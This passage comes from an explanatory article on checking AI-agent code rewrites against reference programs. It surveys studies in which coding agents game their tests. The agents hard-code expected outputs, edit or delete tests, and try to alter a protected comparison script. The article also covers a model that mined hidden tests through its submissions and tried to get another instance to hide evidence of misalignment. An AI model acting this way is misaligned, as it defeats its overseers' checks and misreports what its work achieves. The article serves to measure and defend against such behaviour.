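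*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of choice in a search over candidate programs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler. At one stage it produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table of expected outputs, which it had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search ranked candidates by visible tests alone, so it kept the table. In a rewriting project, an agent could fill such a table just as easily by running the old program.

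### Rebuilding a 2009 shooter

Maurice Heumann and a few volunteers spent three months in 2026 using AI agents to rebuild the C++ source code of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a 2009 shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* describes the project in detail. The reference was the original executable. The agents, running Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read its machine code through an analysis tool and wrote functions meant to match its behavior.

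In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*, they produced about 80% of the game's functions, and the game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. In August, PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик декомпилирует оригинальную Call of Duty* called the game almost completely decompiled, citing a build that launched and drew the menu correctly. The first month's code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had confused parameter types and data layouts, invented some logic and omitted other logic. They had also made looking up a configuration setting orders of magnitude slower.

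The reviewing agent let all this through. Heumann says this was because it had no objective criteria for accepting a function, and because the writing agents' comments justifying their changes influenced it like instructions. The team eventually stripped every comment from the source, which he says helped a lot. The team also tried to salvage the first four weeks of code, which took longer than starting again would have.

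The team then replaced the reviewer's opinion with a comparison of machine code. It compiled the new source with the compiler that had built the original game, and a script compared each function with the original byte for byte. Functions and data sit at different addresses in the two programs, so the script skips the address bytes in calls and data references and checks that they refer to the same targets. The result for each function is either a match or a mismatch, and the build server rechecks recorded matches after later changes.

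An agent can't pass this check by special-casing test inputs, because the check doesn't use any. Identical instructions do the same thing on every input, including reproducing old bugs, as long as the functions they call and the data they use also match. The check mostly errs by rejecting correct code, since correct C++ can compile to different bytes.

The agents immediately tried to cheat anyway. They wrote functions in inline assembly, which puts machine instructions directly into the C++ file, and they repeatedly tried to change the script to make it skip their functions. A function copied in as assembly may well be equivalent to the reference, but it isn't the source code Heumann wanted. He banned assembly and similar shortcuts in the agents' instructions. To protect the script, the build server compares the script's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with a value stored as a secret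 on the server.

Cheaper models had produced "extremely bad results" before the byte check, but its feedback made them usable. Later in the project, 14 of the 16 main agents ran OpenAI's Luna. After almost two more months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched. Heumann believes the remaining 16% are also correct, and IT之家 attributes their mismatches to non-deterministic features and the behaviour of the linker, the tool that joins compiled files into a program. That may be true, but the evidence for those functions is largely that the game runs, as the first month's faulty version also did. Heumann keeps the code private for legal reasons, so outsiders can't fully check his figures, as F-NEWS's *Das Ende geschlossener Software?* points out.

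He estimates the cost at $200,000 to $250,000 at metered prices, although he paid only about €1,200 for flat-rate subscriptions. The method works for few rewrites, because both versions have to come from the same compiler. A harness for a C program rewritten in Rust has to compare outputs, which makes special-casing possible again.

### How often agents game their tests

To measure gaming, a researcher has to know which passes are illegitimate. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) therefore make the tests wrong on purpose. In the "one-off" version of a task, they change one expected value, so a test might require a prime-number function to classify 7 as not prime. In the "conflicting" version, they add a test that contradicts an existing one. They tell the models to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass must be a cheat. Tests for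 real rewrites can also be wrong, as in AdaTrans, where some recorded outputs contradicted the C code.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a single-author preprint, ran part of the same benchmark on newer Claude models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead used hard competition problems and looked for agents that hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests. The table shows how often agents did either on the 145 problems whose tests were sound.

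| Study | Model | Tasks | Gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Repairs to real projects, one wrong expected value | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Repairs to real projects, conflicting tests | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Competition problems, one wrong expected value | 2.9% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Competition problems, one wrong expected value | 43% |
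| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 5.6% |
| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Same | 3.3% |
| Gabor and colleagues | GPT-5 in Codex | Competition problems, sound tests | 0.7% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Same | 2.1% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI | Same | 0.7% |

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Ghosh's models could edit files and run commands, while GPT-5 had no tools on the competition problems, so 43% against 2.9% is not a fair comparison of Sonnet 5.5 with GPT-5. The definitions of gaming also differ. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to a test file. Gabor and colleagues put Gemini's deletion of test files after passing in a milder category, as probably cleanup behaviour learned in training. They also exclude from the gaming rate the 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions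 that handle only some inputs correctly, for example by solving small cases and returning a fixed answer for large ones. An owner comparing a rewrite with a reference would want to reject those solutions too.

Agents game a check much more often when honest work can't pass it. Gabor and colleagues gave agents nine further problems whose tests reject some valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. A harness that raises false alarms, say because it compares timestamps, therefore wastes an agent's time and also gives it a task it can finish only by cheating.

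The methods vary by model. On the conflicting repairs, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, redefined what counts as equal, or counted calls so that the same call would return a different result the second time. Ghosh's newer Claude models left no edited tests behind, although his set-up allowed edits. All 55 cheats he examined in detail were special cases, and 16 of them were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test, so cheating evidently does not require repeated test failures. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repairs only from 33% to 38%.

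*SpecBench* covers much larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Its visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and its held-out tests combine the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the held-out ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare. More often the features didn't work together because of ordinary bugs, which are just as bad for the program's owner. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added.

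More repair didn't reliably close the gap. In the same group's earlier experiment on speeding up code for graphics processors, agents improved the score they could see more often than they improved the speed of realistic workloads. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

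| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The standard rule may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheats as successes partly measures how well the model finds holes in the tests. If a company reports only that its agent's rewrite "passed", and nobody looked for cheating, it is in effect using the counting method in the last row.

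In some tasks, METR saw the model cheat by using its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, which matters particularly for rewrites. Keeping held-out inputs out of the agent's folder is therefore not enough if the agent's code can read them when it runs and send information back.

### What each countermeasure stops

**A harness the agent can't write to** stops edits to tests, expected results and comparison rules. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and, before scoring, restored any that had changed. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Legitimate performance stayed high, but special-casing was still possible. The protection has to cover everything that affects the verdict. A hash of the comparison script, like Heumann's, doesn't protect the compiler settings, the list of functions to compare or the copy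 of the reference. Ghosh copied the agent's files out after its container (an isolated environment) had stopped and ran the final tests elsewhere, so the agent couldn't interfere with them.

**Separate processes** for the reference, the rewrite and the comparison prevent the rewrite from tampering with the comparison from inside. If the rewrite can only send bytes to the harness, it can't redefine what counts as equal. Starting a new process for every input, with no storage that persists between runs, also prevents it from counting calls. The rewrite should run on a machine that doesn't contain the reference. Otherwise it could forward each request to the reference and return the answer, which would pass any comparison of outputs but fail once the owner removes the reference.

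**Held-out inputs** are the main defence against special-casing. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer legitimate tasks. A rewriting project can avoid most of that loss by giving the agent plenty of visible inputs and generating fresh ones for every check, because running the reference gives the correct output for each. Few of the translators in Hassnain's survey have reported results on held-out inputs.

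Fresh inputs help only if they cover cases that the visible ones miss. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, but three of Claude Code's incomplete solutions passed both the visible and held-back tests because both sets missed the same cases. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It passed all of a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but 83.3% of their held-out tests. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted, and the standard suite doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. To check whether an agent has special-cased a particular input, *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends changing that input slightly and running the code again.

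**Human review of harness changes** is practical even when nobody can read the rewrite, because a harness change may be only ten lines long when the port adds a million. The agent can propose a change, and a person checks it for looser tolerances, new exclusions and removed comparisons before deciding whether to accept it. Reviewers don't need to check new expected outputs one by one, because the harness can regenerate them by running the reference. The evidence for this measure comes from practice rather than trials. Engineers found the assertions that Claude had weakened during Anthropic's API migration, but nobody knows how many such changes reviewers miss. The shooter project also suggests that reviewers should look at a change before reading the agent's explanation of it.

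Mutation analysis after each change can reveal a weakened harness without anyone reading the harness code. If the harness caught 90% of planted bugs yesterday and catches 60% today, someone should find out why before accepting another passing result. The analysis can also expose a rewrite that stores the answers to its tests, because the tested inputs never reach the general code and the harness misses bugs planted there. The planted bugs should change from run to run and stay hidden from the agent, which could otherwise tune the harness to catch only those bugs.

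Telling the agent not to cheat works better than one might expect. Ghosh added one sentence to the instructions for Sonnet 5.5 and counted the cheats on the same 60 tasks:

| Added sentence | Cheats out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Honest passes on the normal versions of the tasks did not fall. Zhong and colleagues saw a similarly large effect when they told GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Its cheating rate on competition problems with such conflicts fell from 92% to 1%. Letting agents flag a faulty task and quit cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These measures take almost no effort to add, but they depend on the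 model's cooperation, so they should supplement the technical barriers.

Asking the agent what it did and reviewing its transcript also help to expose cheating. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the model named the special case in all 55 runs where it had cheated. Sonnet and Opus accounted for 52 of those runs and never mentioned the special case before being asked. A second model that judged the transcripts caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, whereas fixed rules applied to the recorded actions caught 27 cheats. Model judges do worse on larger code. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, they detected 86% to 89% of cheats on competition problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs to real projects.

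### Faults placed on purpose

The agents in these experiments took shortcuts to pass tests. A different danger is a rewrite that gives the right output on nearly every input but contains a fault that someone, or the model itself, planted to take effect later. Ghosh's agents showed no sign of this and admitted cheating when asked. But METR reports that in some incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. An owner therefore can't assume that a second copy of the model would report a planted fault.

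Random testing is weak evidence against such a fault, because whoever places it can choose a trigger that random inputs almost never hit. One diverging input is enough to exploit the fault if somebody can send it at will. Old test files don't help much, since the author can choose a trigger they don't contain. Listing the code that no test has executed is more useful. The list may be short enough for a person to read and check for branches that have no basis in the reference, which a rewrite should rarely need. A trigger hidden inside ordinary arithmetic would not appear on the list.

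A proof over all inputs covers even the rarest trigger, but only within the proof's assumptions. Heimdall, for example, would accept a rewrite that misbehaves only after a call to a kernel helper fails. Someone who plants a fault deliberately may know these assumptions and place the fault where they don't hold. Where possible, the owner can have the program enforce the assumptions when it runs, for example by rejecting any list longer than a bounded proof covers.

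## When the reference is wrong or shares its author with the rewrite

If a rewrite contains a fault and the reference doesn't, a thorough enough comparison will find it. But if the fault is in the reference, a rewrite that copies it will pass, while one that fixes it will be reported as a mismatch.

Microsoft Excel's calendar is a well-known case. Excel stores each date as a number of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1, and wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 made the same mistake, and Microsoft kept it so that Excel could use Lotus worksheets. Excel therefore stores 1 January 2026 as 46,023 instead of the correct 46,022. A rewrite with a correct calendar would differ from Excel on every date after February 1900.

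### Matching bugs or fixing them

The main reason to keep a bug is that people depend on it. Old worksheets store dates as Excel's day numbers, so a version with the correct calendar would read 46,023 as 2 January instead of 1 January, and every modern date in those files would move by a day. With enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation specifies. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Asking users which quirks they need doesn't work well, because most of them don't know. For example, the owner of a script that searches a log for a misspelt error message may never have noticed the mistake, but the script will stop working when somebody corrects the spelling.

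Some bugs, however, are too harmful to keep, and memory errors are only one kind. If a billing program overcharges customers, a rewrite that copies the error will keep overcharging them. Copying a bug also makes the new code worse, because it needs extra logic to imitate the mistake and a comment to stop the next person or agent from fixing it.

It makes sense to match the old program by default and have a person approve each exception. The cleanest way to make an exception is to fix the old program and compare the rewrite with the corrected version, which doesn't shrink *D*. If nobody can still change and build the old program, the harness needs a rule specifying the new result. For the calendar, the rule would be that the rewrite's number is one less than Excel's for every date after February 1900. Excluding those dates from the comparison would also remove the divergences, but it would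 leave only January and February 1900 to compare.

An agent may also repair a bug without telling anyone. In one of the five defects that Hassnain counted in His2Trans's text-buffer library, the Rust is right and the C is wrong. An owner who finds such a divergence should examine it before telling the agent to undo the change, because it reveals a bug in the old program.

### One misunderstanding on both sides

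Sometimes the old program no longer runs, or a new feature has no old program to compare with. A model may then write the specification or the expected outputs as well as the code. Suppose a model has only the sentence "pack four bytes into a 32-bit number" and assumes that the first byte, o1, belongs in the highest position. For the input (24, 211, 56, 46), it writes down 416,495,662 as the expected output. Its code returns the same number, so the test passes. The original C function returned 775,475,992, but the test doesn't use that result. More tests written this way wouldn't help, because their expected outputs would contain the same mistake. If the C function still runs, running it once on this input would reveal the mistake.

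Comparing two things that the same model wrote still catches slips that affect only one of them, such as a wrong constant. Asking a different model to write the specification should catch more, but how much more depends on how often separate authors make the same mistake, which engineers were arguing about long before language models existed.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one set of requirements, without talking to each other. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the answer most of them give. A simpler arrangement compares two programs and reacts when they disagree. The Airbus A310 used this for its slats and flaps, disconnecting the system if the two programs differed by too much for too long. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and assuming the output was correct whenever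 they agreed. These methods all rely on the programs failing independently, so that they rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections and checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults.

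All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed on an input if any result differed from that of a carefully tested 28th program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 inputs would have made two or more fail. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance.

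Students who had never met made the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If they had been independent, they would have failed together on about

323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3

inputs. In fact, the Irvine program failed on every one of the 323 inputs that defeated the Virginia program. In another case, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers when the comparison has limited precision. At least two students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the requirements that would explain the faults they had examined, and about half of all the faults affected more than one program.

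The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. The two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of the critics' studies had tested for independence, and that the studies that published failure rates had produced much less reliable programs. A later NASA project used a stricter process to produce 20 programs at four universities, and their failures were not independent either.

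In their own study of six programs, the critics found one identical pair of faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance, and another pair among the 11 they found afterwards. The numbers are small, but they suggest that shared faults are more likely to survive testing. A plausible reason, given by Knight and Leveson, is that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

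The experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless. One program failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a majority of three programs failed about 40 times in a million, which is 17 times better. Three independent programs with that average failure rate would have done far better still, with a majority failing about

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 1.5 in a million.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify assuming programs fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion inputs would take three billion runs without a joint failure.

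### How correlation hides errors

For a rewrite, the two programs are the specification and the new code. Suppose each is wrong on a share *p* of inputs, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur on the same inputs. The share of inputs on which both are wrong is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 1%, this gives:

| Correlation *r* | Both wrong, per million inputs | Share of the code's errors that the comparison may miss |
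|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 51% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which the reference and the rewrite give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the comparison still reports a divergence, but for a yes-or-no result, two wrong answers are always the same.

Dividing the formula by *p* gives the share of errors that the comparison may miss, *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). When errors are rare, this is close to *r*. A better model makes fewer errors, but if *r* stays at 0.5, the comparison may still miss about half of them. Adding test inputs doesn't change this share either.

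### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with N-version programming again because many versions of a program are now easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original requirements to 23 models and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

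| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but still almost four times as often as they would if failures were independent. That ratio understates the problem, because one very poor program raises the expected number of joint failures. The Rust programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected under independence. The 21 programs with failures form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often across different languages and different companies' models.

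Most of these failures come from one geometric mistake. The requirements ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle has a radius of 5.05, although a circle of radius 1 can contain them. If one agent had written the specification and another the code, both could have made this mistake, and the code would then have agreed with the specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also traced most of the students' joint failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in geometry.

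Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about voting, because majority votes among three programs failed 131 times per million on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of this gain comes from outvoting the one poor program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would average about 173.

A broader study points the same way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 competition problems in five languages. They measured how much a vote among three solutions improved reliability, as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have given:

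| How the three solutions were chosen | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| At least two models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| At least two languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| At least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Having a different model write the specification should therefore help more than giving the same model different instructions. Pairs of weak models tended to fail together, and the best results came from combining GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were the least correlated. Errors coincided more often on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are also the inputs most likely to expose a faulty rewrite. The study leaves out the largest current models and covers only problems that many solutions got partly wrong, so its percentages may not carry over to a stronger model on routine code.

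These code studies count a joint failure even if the two programs return different wrong answers. Studies of multiple-choice questions show how often the wrong answers are the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so wrong answers probably match more often than they would for programs that return a number or a file.

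Forecasts allow a wider range of answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too.

It isn't clear whether better models will help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided the simple mistakes that weaker models share. An owner can't assume either result for a new pair of models, so the safest approach is to give both models some old functions whose correct behaviour is known and count how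 often they return the same wrong answer.

### Judging a specification without an original

When there is no old program to run, comparing a specification with the code can still reveal some faults in the specification. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) defines an "equivalence score" for programs in Dafny, a language in which a programmer writes the specification beside the code and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification.

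A verifier normally proves only that the code satisfies the specification, which isn't enough if the specification is too weak. One of their examples is a function that returns the larger of two numbers *a* and *b*, with a specification that requires only that the result be at least *a*. The code satisfies this, but for *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 the specification also allows 3, 4 or 100. The equivalence score therefore requires a second proof, that every value the specification allows equals the code's result. Here that proof fails, because 4 is allowed and the code returns 5. It would succeed if the specification also required the result to be at least *b* and to be one of the two numbers.

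The second proof is too strict for specifications that deliberately leave a choice open. If a function may return records with equal keys in any order, a good specification allows several results and the code returns one of them. The code can correctly refine the specification and still not receive the score.

The score also can't detect a misunderstanding shared by the code and the specification. If the code wrongly returns the smaller number and the specification also requires the smaller number, both proofs succeed. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. In their experiments, the model Claude 4 stood in for the user. When they tested Grok 4 as the translator, Claude 4 judged 83% of its translations successful, so about one in six of the translations a user relied on might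 be inaccurate.

The benchmark contains 2,389 problems: 2,174 from the programming site LeetCode and 215 new ones generated with a model's help. Claude 4 Sonnet had solved 76% of CloverBench, an older and easier set, but it solved none of the new generated problems, even with four attempts at each. GPT-5 did best at producing matching code and specifications, at 2.65%, but many of its solutions were for a simpler problem than the one posed. These near-zero results are probably out of date, because in May 2026 Science to Startup, a site that summarises research, listed a framework built on Claude Code with high success rates in both writing specifications and verifying programs.

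The results for specifications written by people will stay relevant longer. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 problems with expert-written specifications from an earlier benchmark. Reviewers had already found faults in five, and the equivalence score exposed problems in nine more, so 14 of the 50 had an error or an ambiguity in the specification or the code. One specification for changing an array did not require its length to stay the same. Testing can find such gaps with less effort than proof. The blog Proofs and Intuitions (2026) reports that randomly generated tests showed that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak. For the function above, a tester could pick random pairs of numbers, propose a few wrong answers for each, and check whether the specification rejects them.

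### Reading only the specification

If a machine can prove that code matches its specification, people might not need to read the code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that automatic verification becomes necessary once people can't review everything that AI systems write. Willison (2025) relays computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary programming because it makes the tools easier to use and produces the code that most needs them.

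The argument works best when the specification is short and doesn't change. Anthropic's machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal case. Anthropic's agents took nearly two weeks and wrote about six billion tokens, far more than anyone could read. The theorem is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Since the formal statement is the one in Lean's mathematical library, a reader who trusts that library and the proof checker doesn't need to read the proof. Ordinary software rarely has such a short specification, although Cedar's Lean model comes reasonably close, since one person could read it in an afternoon.

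Even a short specification needs more than one careful reading. Experts wrote the 50 specifications that Zeng and colleagues examined, and most were for small functions, yet more than a quarter of the examples had a problem. Readers also tend to check what is written and overlook what is missing. Besides the overflow in Lean's runtime, fuzzing of the verified Lean compression library found an input that could make the service unavailable. According to jmason.ie (2026), the cause was a missing specification, so the proofs did not cover it. Readers will do better if they can also run the specification on examples and see which wrong answers it accepts. They also need to know who wrote it. In a project like Lean Squad, where agents write both the specifications and the proofs, a person may be able to notice a shared misunderstanding only by reading the specifications.

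The argument is much weaker when the specification is a large old program. Bun's half a million lines of Zig would take more than 1,000 hours to read at 500 lines an hour, and nobody will do that to avoid reading the Rust. In many companies, the people who wrote the old program have left, and no one can explain why it rounds a number in one place and truncates it in another. A proof of equivalence would show that the new program does the same thing as the old one, but not whether either is right.

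Such a proof would still be valuable. After years of use, many of an old program's worst faults have been found and fixed, and users have learned to work around others. The owner of a rewrite often needs to know only that it is no worse than the old program. But that assurance rests on the old program's history of use, not on a specification that someone has read and approved, and it doesn't extend to inputs that users never sent.

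Owners of large old programs can still write short specifications for the behaviour they care about most. In an accounting system, one rule might be that an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines plus tax. A harness can check both the old program and the rewrite against that rule while it compares them with each other. If only the rewrite breaks the rule, the rewrite is at fault. If both break it in the same way, the owner has found an inherited bug that the comparison alone would have missed.

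## What matching outputs leave unchecked when nobody reads the code

Two programs can return the same output for every input and still differ in ways that matter. One may take a thousand times as long, reveal a secret key through its timing, contact a server that the other doesn't, or be much harder to change. A harness finds these differences only if somebody chose to measure them, and when nobody reads the code, nobody can notice the rest by accident.

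### A database that passed its tests

SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examines a Rust version that one developer had a language model write from scratch. The Rust version has 576,000 lines in 625 files, 3.7 times as much code as SQLite. It compiles, passes all its own tests, and reads and writes SQLite's file format.

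The article compares both engines using the same benchmark program on a table of 100 rows. Looking up rows by primary key, the column that identifies each row, took 0.09 milliseconds in SQLite and 1,815.43 milliseconds in the rewrite.

| Operation on 100 rows | Rewrite's time as a multiple of SQLite's |
|---|---|
| Inserts grouped in one transaction | 298 |
| Inserts one at a time | 1,857 |
| Updates and deletes | over 2,800 |
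| Lookups by primary key | 20,171 |

The slow lookups start in the query planner, the part of a database that decides how to find the rows that match a query. SQLite stores each table as a B-tree, a sorted structure that it can search by row number in a few steps. If a table declares `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, `id` is another name for the row number, so SQLite can find the row where `id = 5` by searching the tree directly.

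The rewrite also has a B-tree with a working search function, but its planner uses that function only if the query refers to the column as `rowid`, `_rowid_` or `oid`. The rewrite records that `id` is the primary key, but the planner never uses that information. So for a query on `id`, the rewrite reads every row and compares its `id` with 5. A B-tree search would return the same row, so a harness that compares query results would find no difference, however many queries it ran.

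For 100 lookups in a 100-row table, the rewrite makes 10,000 comparisons, while a tree search needs about 700 steps. That is only 14 times as many, so the planner can't account for the whole factor of 20,171. Each lookup takes about 18 milliseconds and each separate insert about 26, which suggests that at this size most of the time goes to work the rewrite repeats for every statement. For example, the article says the rewrite copies and recompiles a query it has already parsed, allocates a new block of memory for every page it reads, and rebuilds its description of all the tables after each commit. The planner's mistake matters more as the table grows. With a million rows, a tree search takes about 20 steps per lookup, while the rewrite makes a million comparisons.

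This is one benchmark on one machine, but a difference this large can't be measurement noise. The author found the cause by measuring first, then reading the parts of the code that the measurements pointed to. Reading all 576,000 lines would take more than 1,100 hours at 500 lines an hour. Someone reading the code without the measurements might have approved it, because most of the slow choices, such as copying data instead of sharing it, look cautious on their own.

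Memory use can go wrong in the same way. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a 156-byte ZIP file whose header lists several exabytes of data. The partly verified Lean compression library tries to allocate that much memory and crashes, while `unzip` first checks the listed size against the size of the file. The library's proofs don't cover this code, and comparing the two programs on ordinary archives would not reveal the problem.

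### Timing that depends on a secret

In cryptographic code, running time can be a security hole even when the program is fast. Suppose a server accepts a message only if it carries the right 16-byte tag, which the server computes from the message and a secret key. The old C code compares the two tags like this:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff | (tag[i] xor expected[i])
accept if diff == 0
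```

Two bytes `xor` to zero only if they are equal, so `diff` is zero exactly when all 16 bytes match. A model generating clean, idiomatic code could easily replace the loop with `accept if tag == expected`. The two versions agree on every pair of tags, so the rewrite would pass any amount of differential testing, and a solver could prove them equivalent.

The original loop always does the same amount of work, but an ordinary comparison can stop at the first byte that differs. If it checks one byte at a time, the server takes slightly longer to reject a forged tag whose first byte is right. An attacker can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. Finding the whole 16-byte tag this way takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128, though each guess must be repeated often enough to average out the noise. Many libraries compare several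 bytes at once, which makes the attack harder. Paul Kocher showed as early as 1996 that timing can reveal secret keys.

Comparing the rewrite with the reference is the wrong test for this property. The tester has to compare the rewrite with itself, using the same public input *p* and two different secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂:

for all *p*, *s*₁, *s*₂: leak(*W*(*p*, *s*₁)) = leak(*W*(*p*, *s*₂))

Here leak is the sequence of branches the program takes and memory addresses it uses, excluding the final accept-or-reject decision, which the attacker learns anyway. The original loop satisfies this condition, but the short version doesn't, because the secret determines where its comparison stops.

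The check should examine the compiled program, since a compiler can turn source code without branches into machine code with them. A simpler test is to send the server many tags wrong in the first byte and many wrong only in the last, then compare the average response times. A clear difference confirms a leak, but finding none is weaker evidence that there is no leak, because an attacker may be able to take more measurements than the tester did.

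### Files, network access and dependencies

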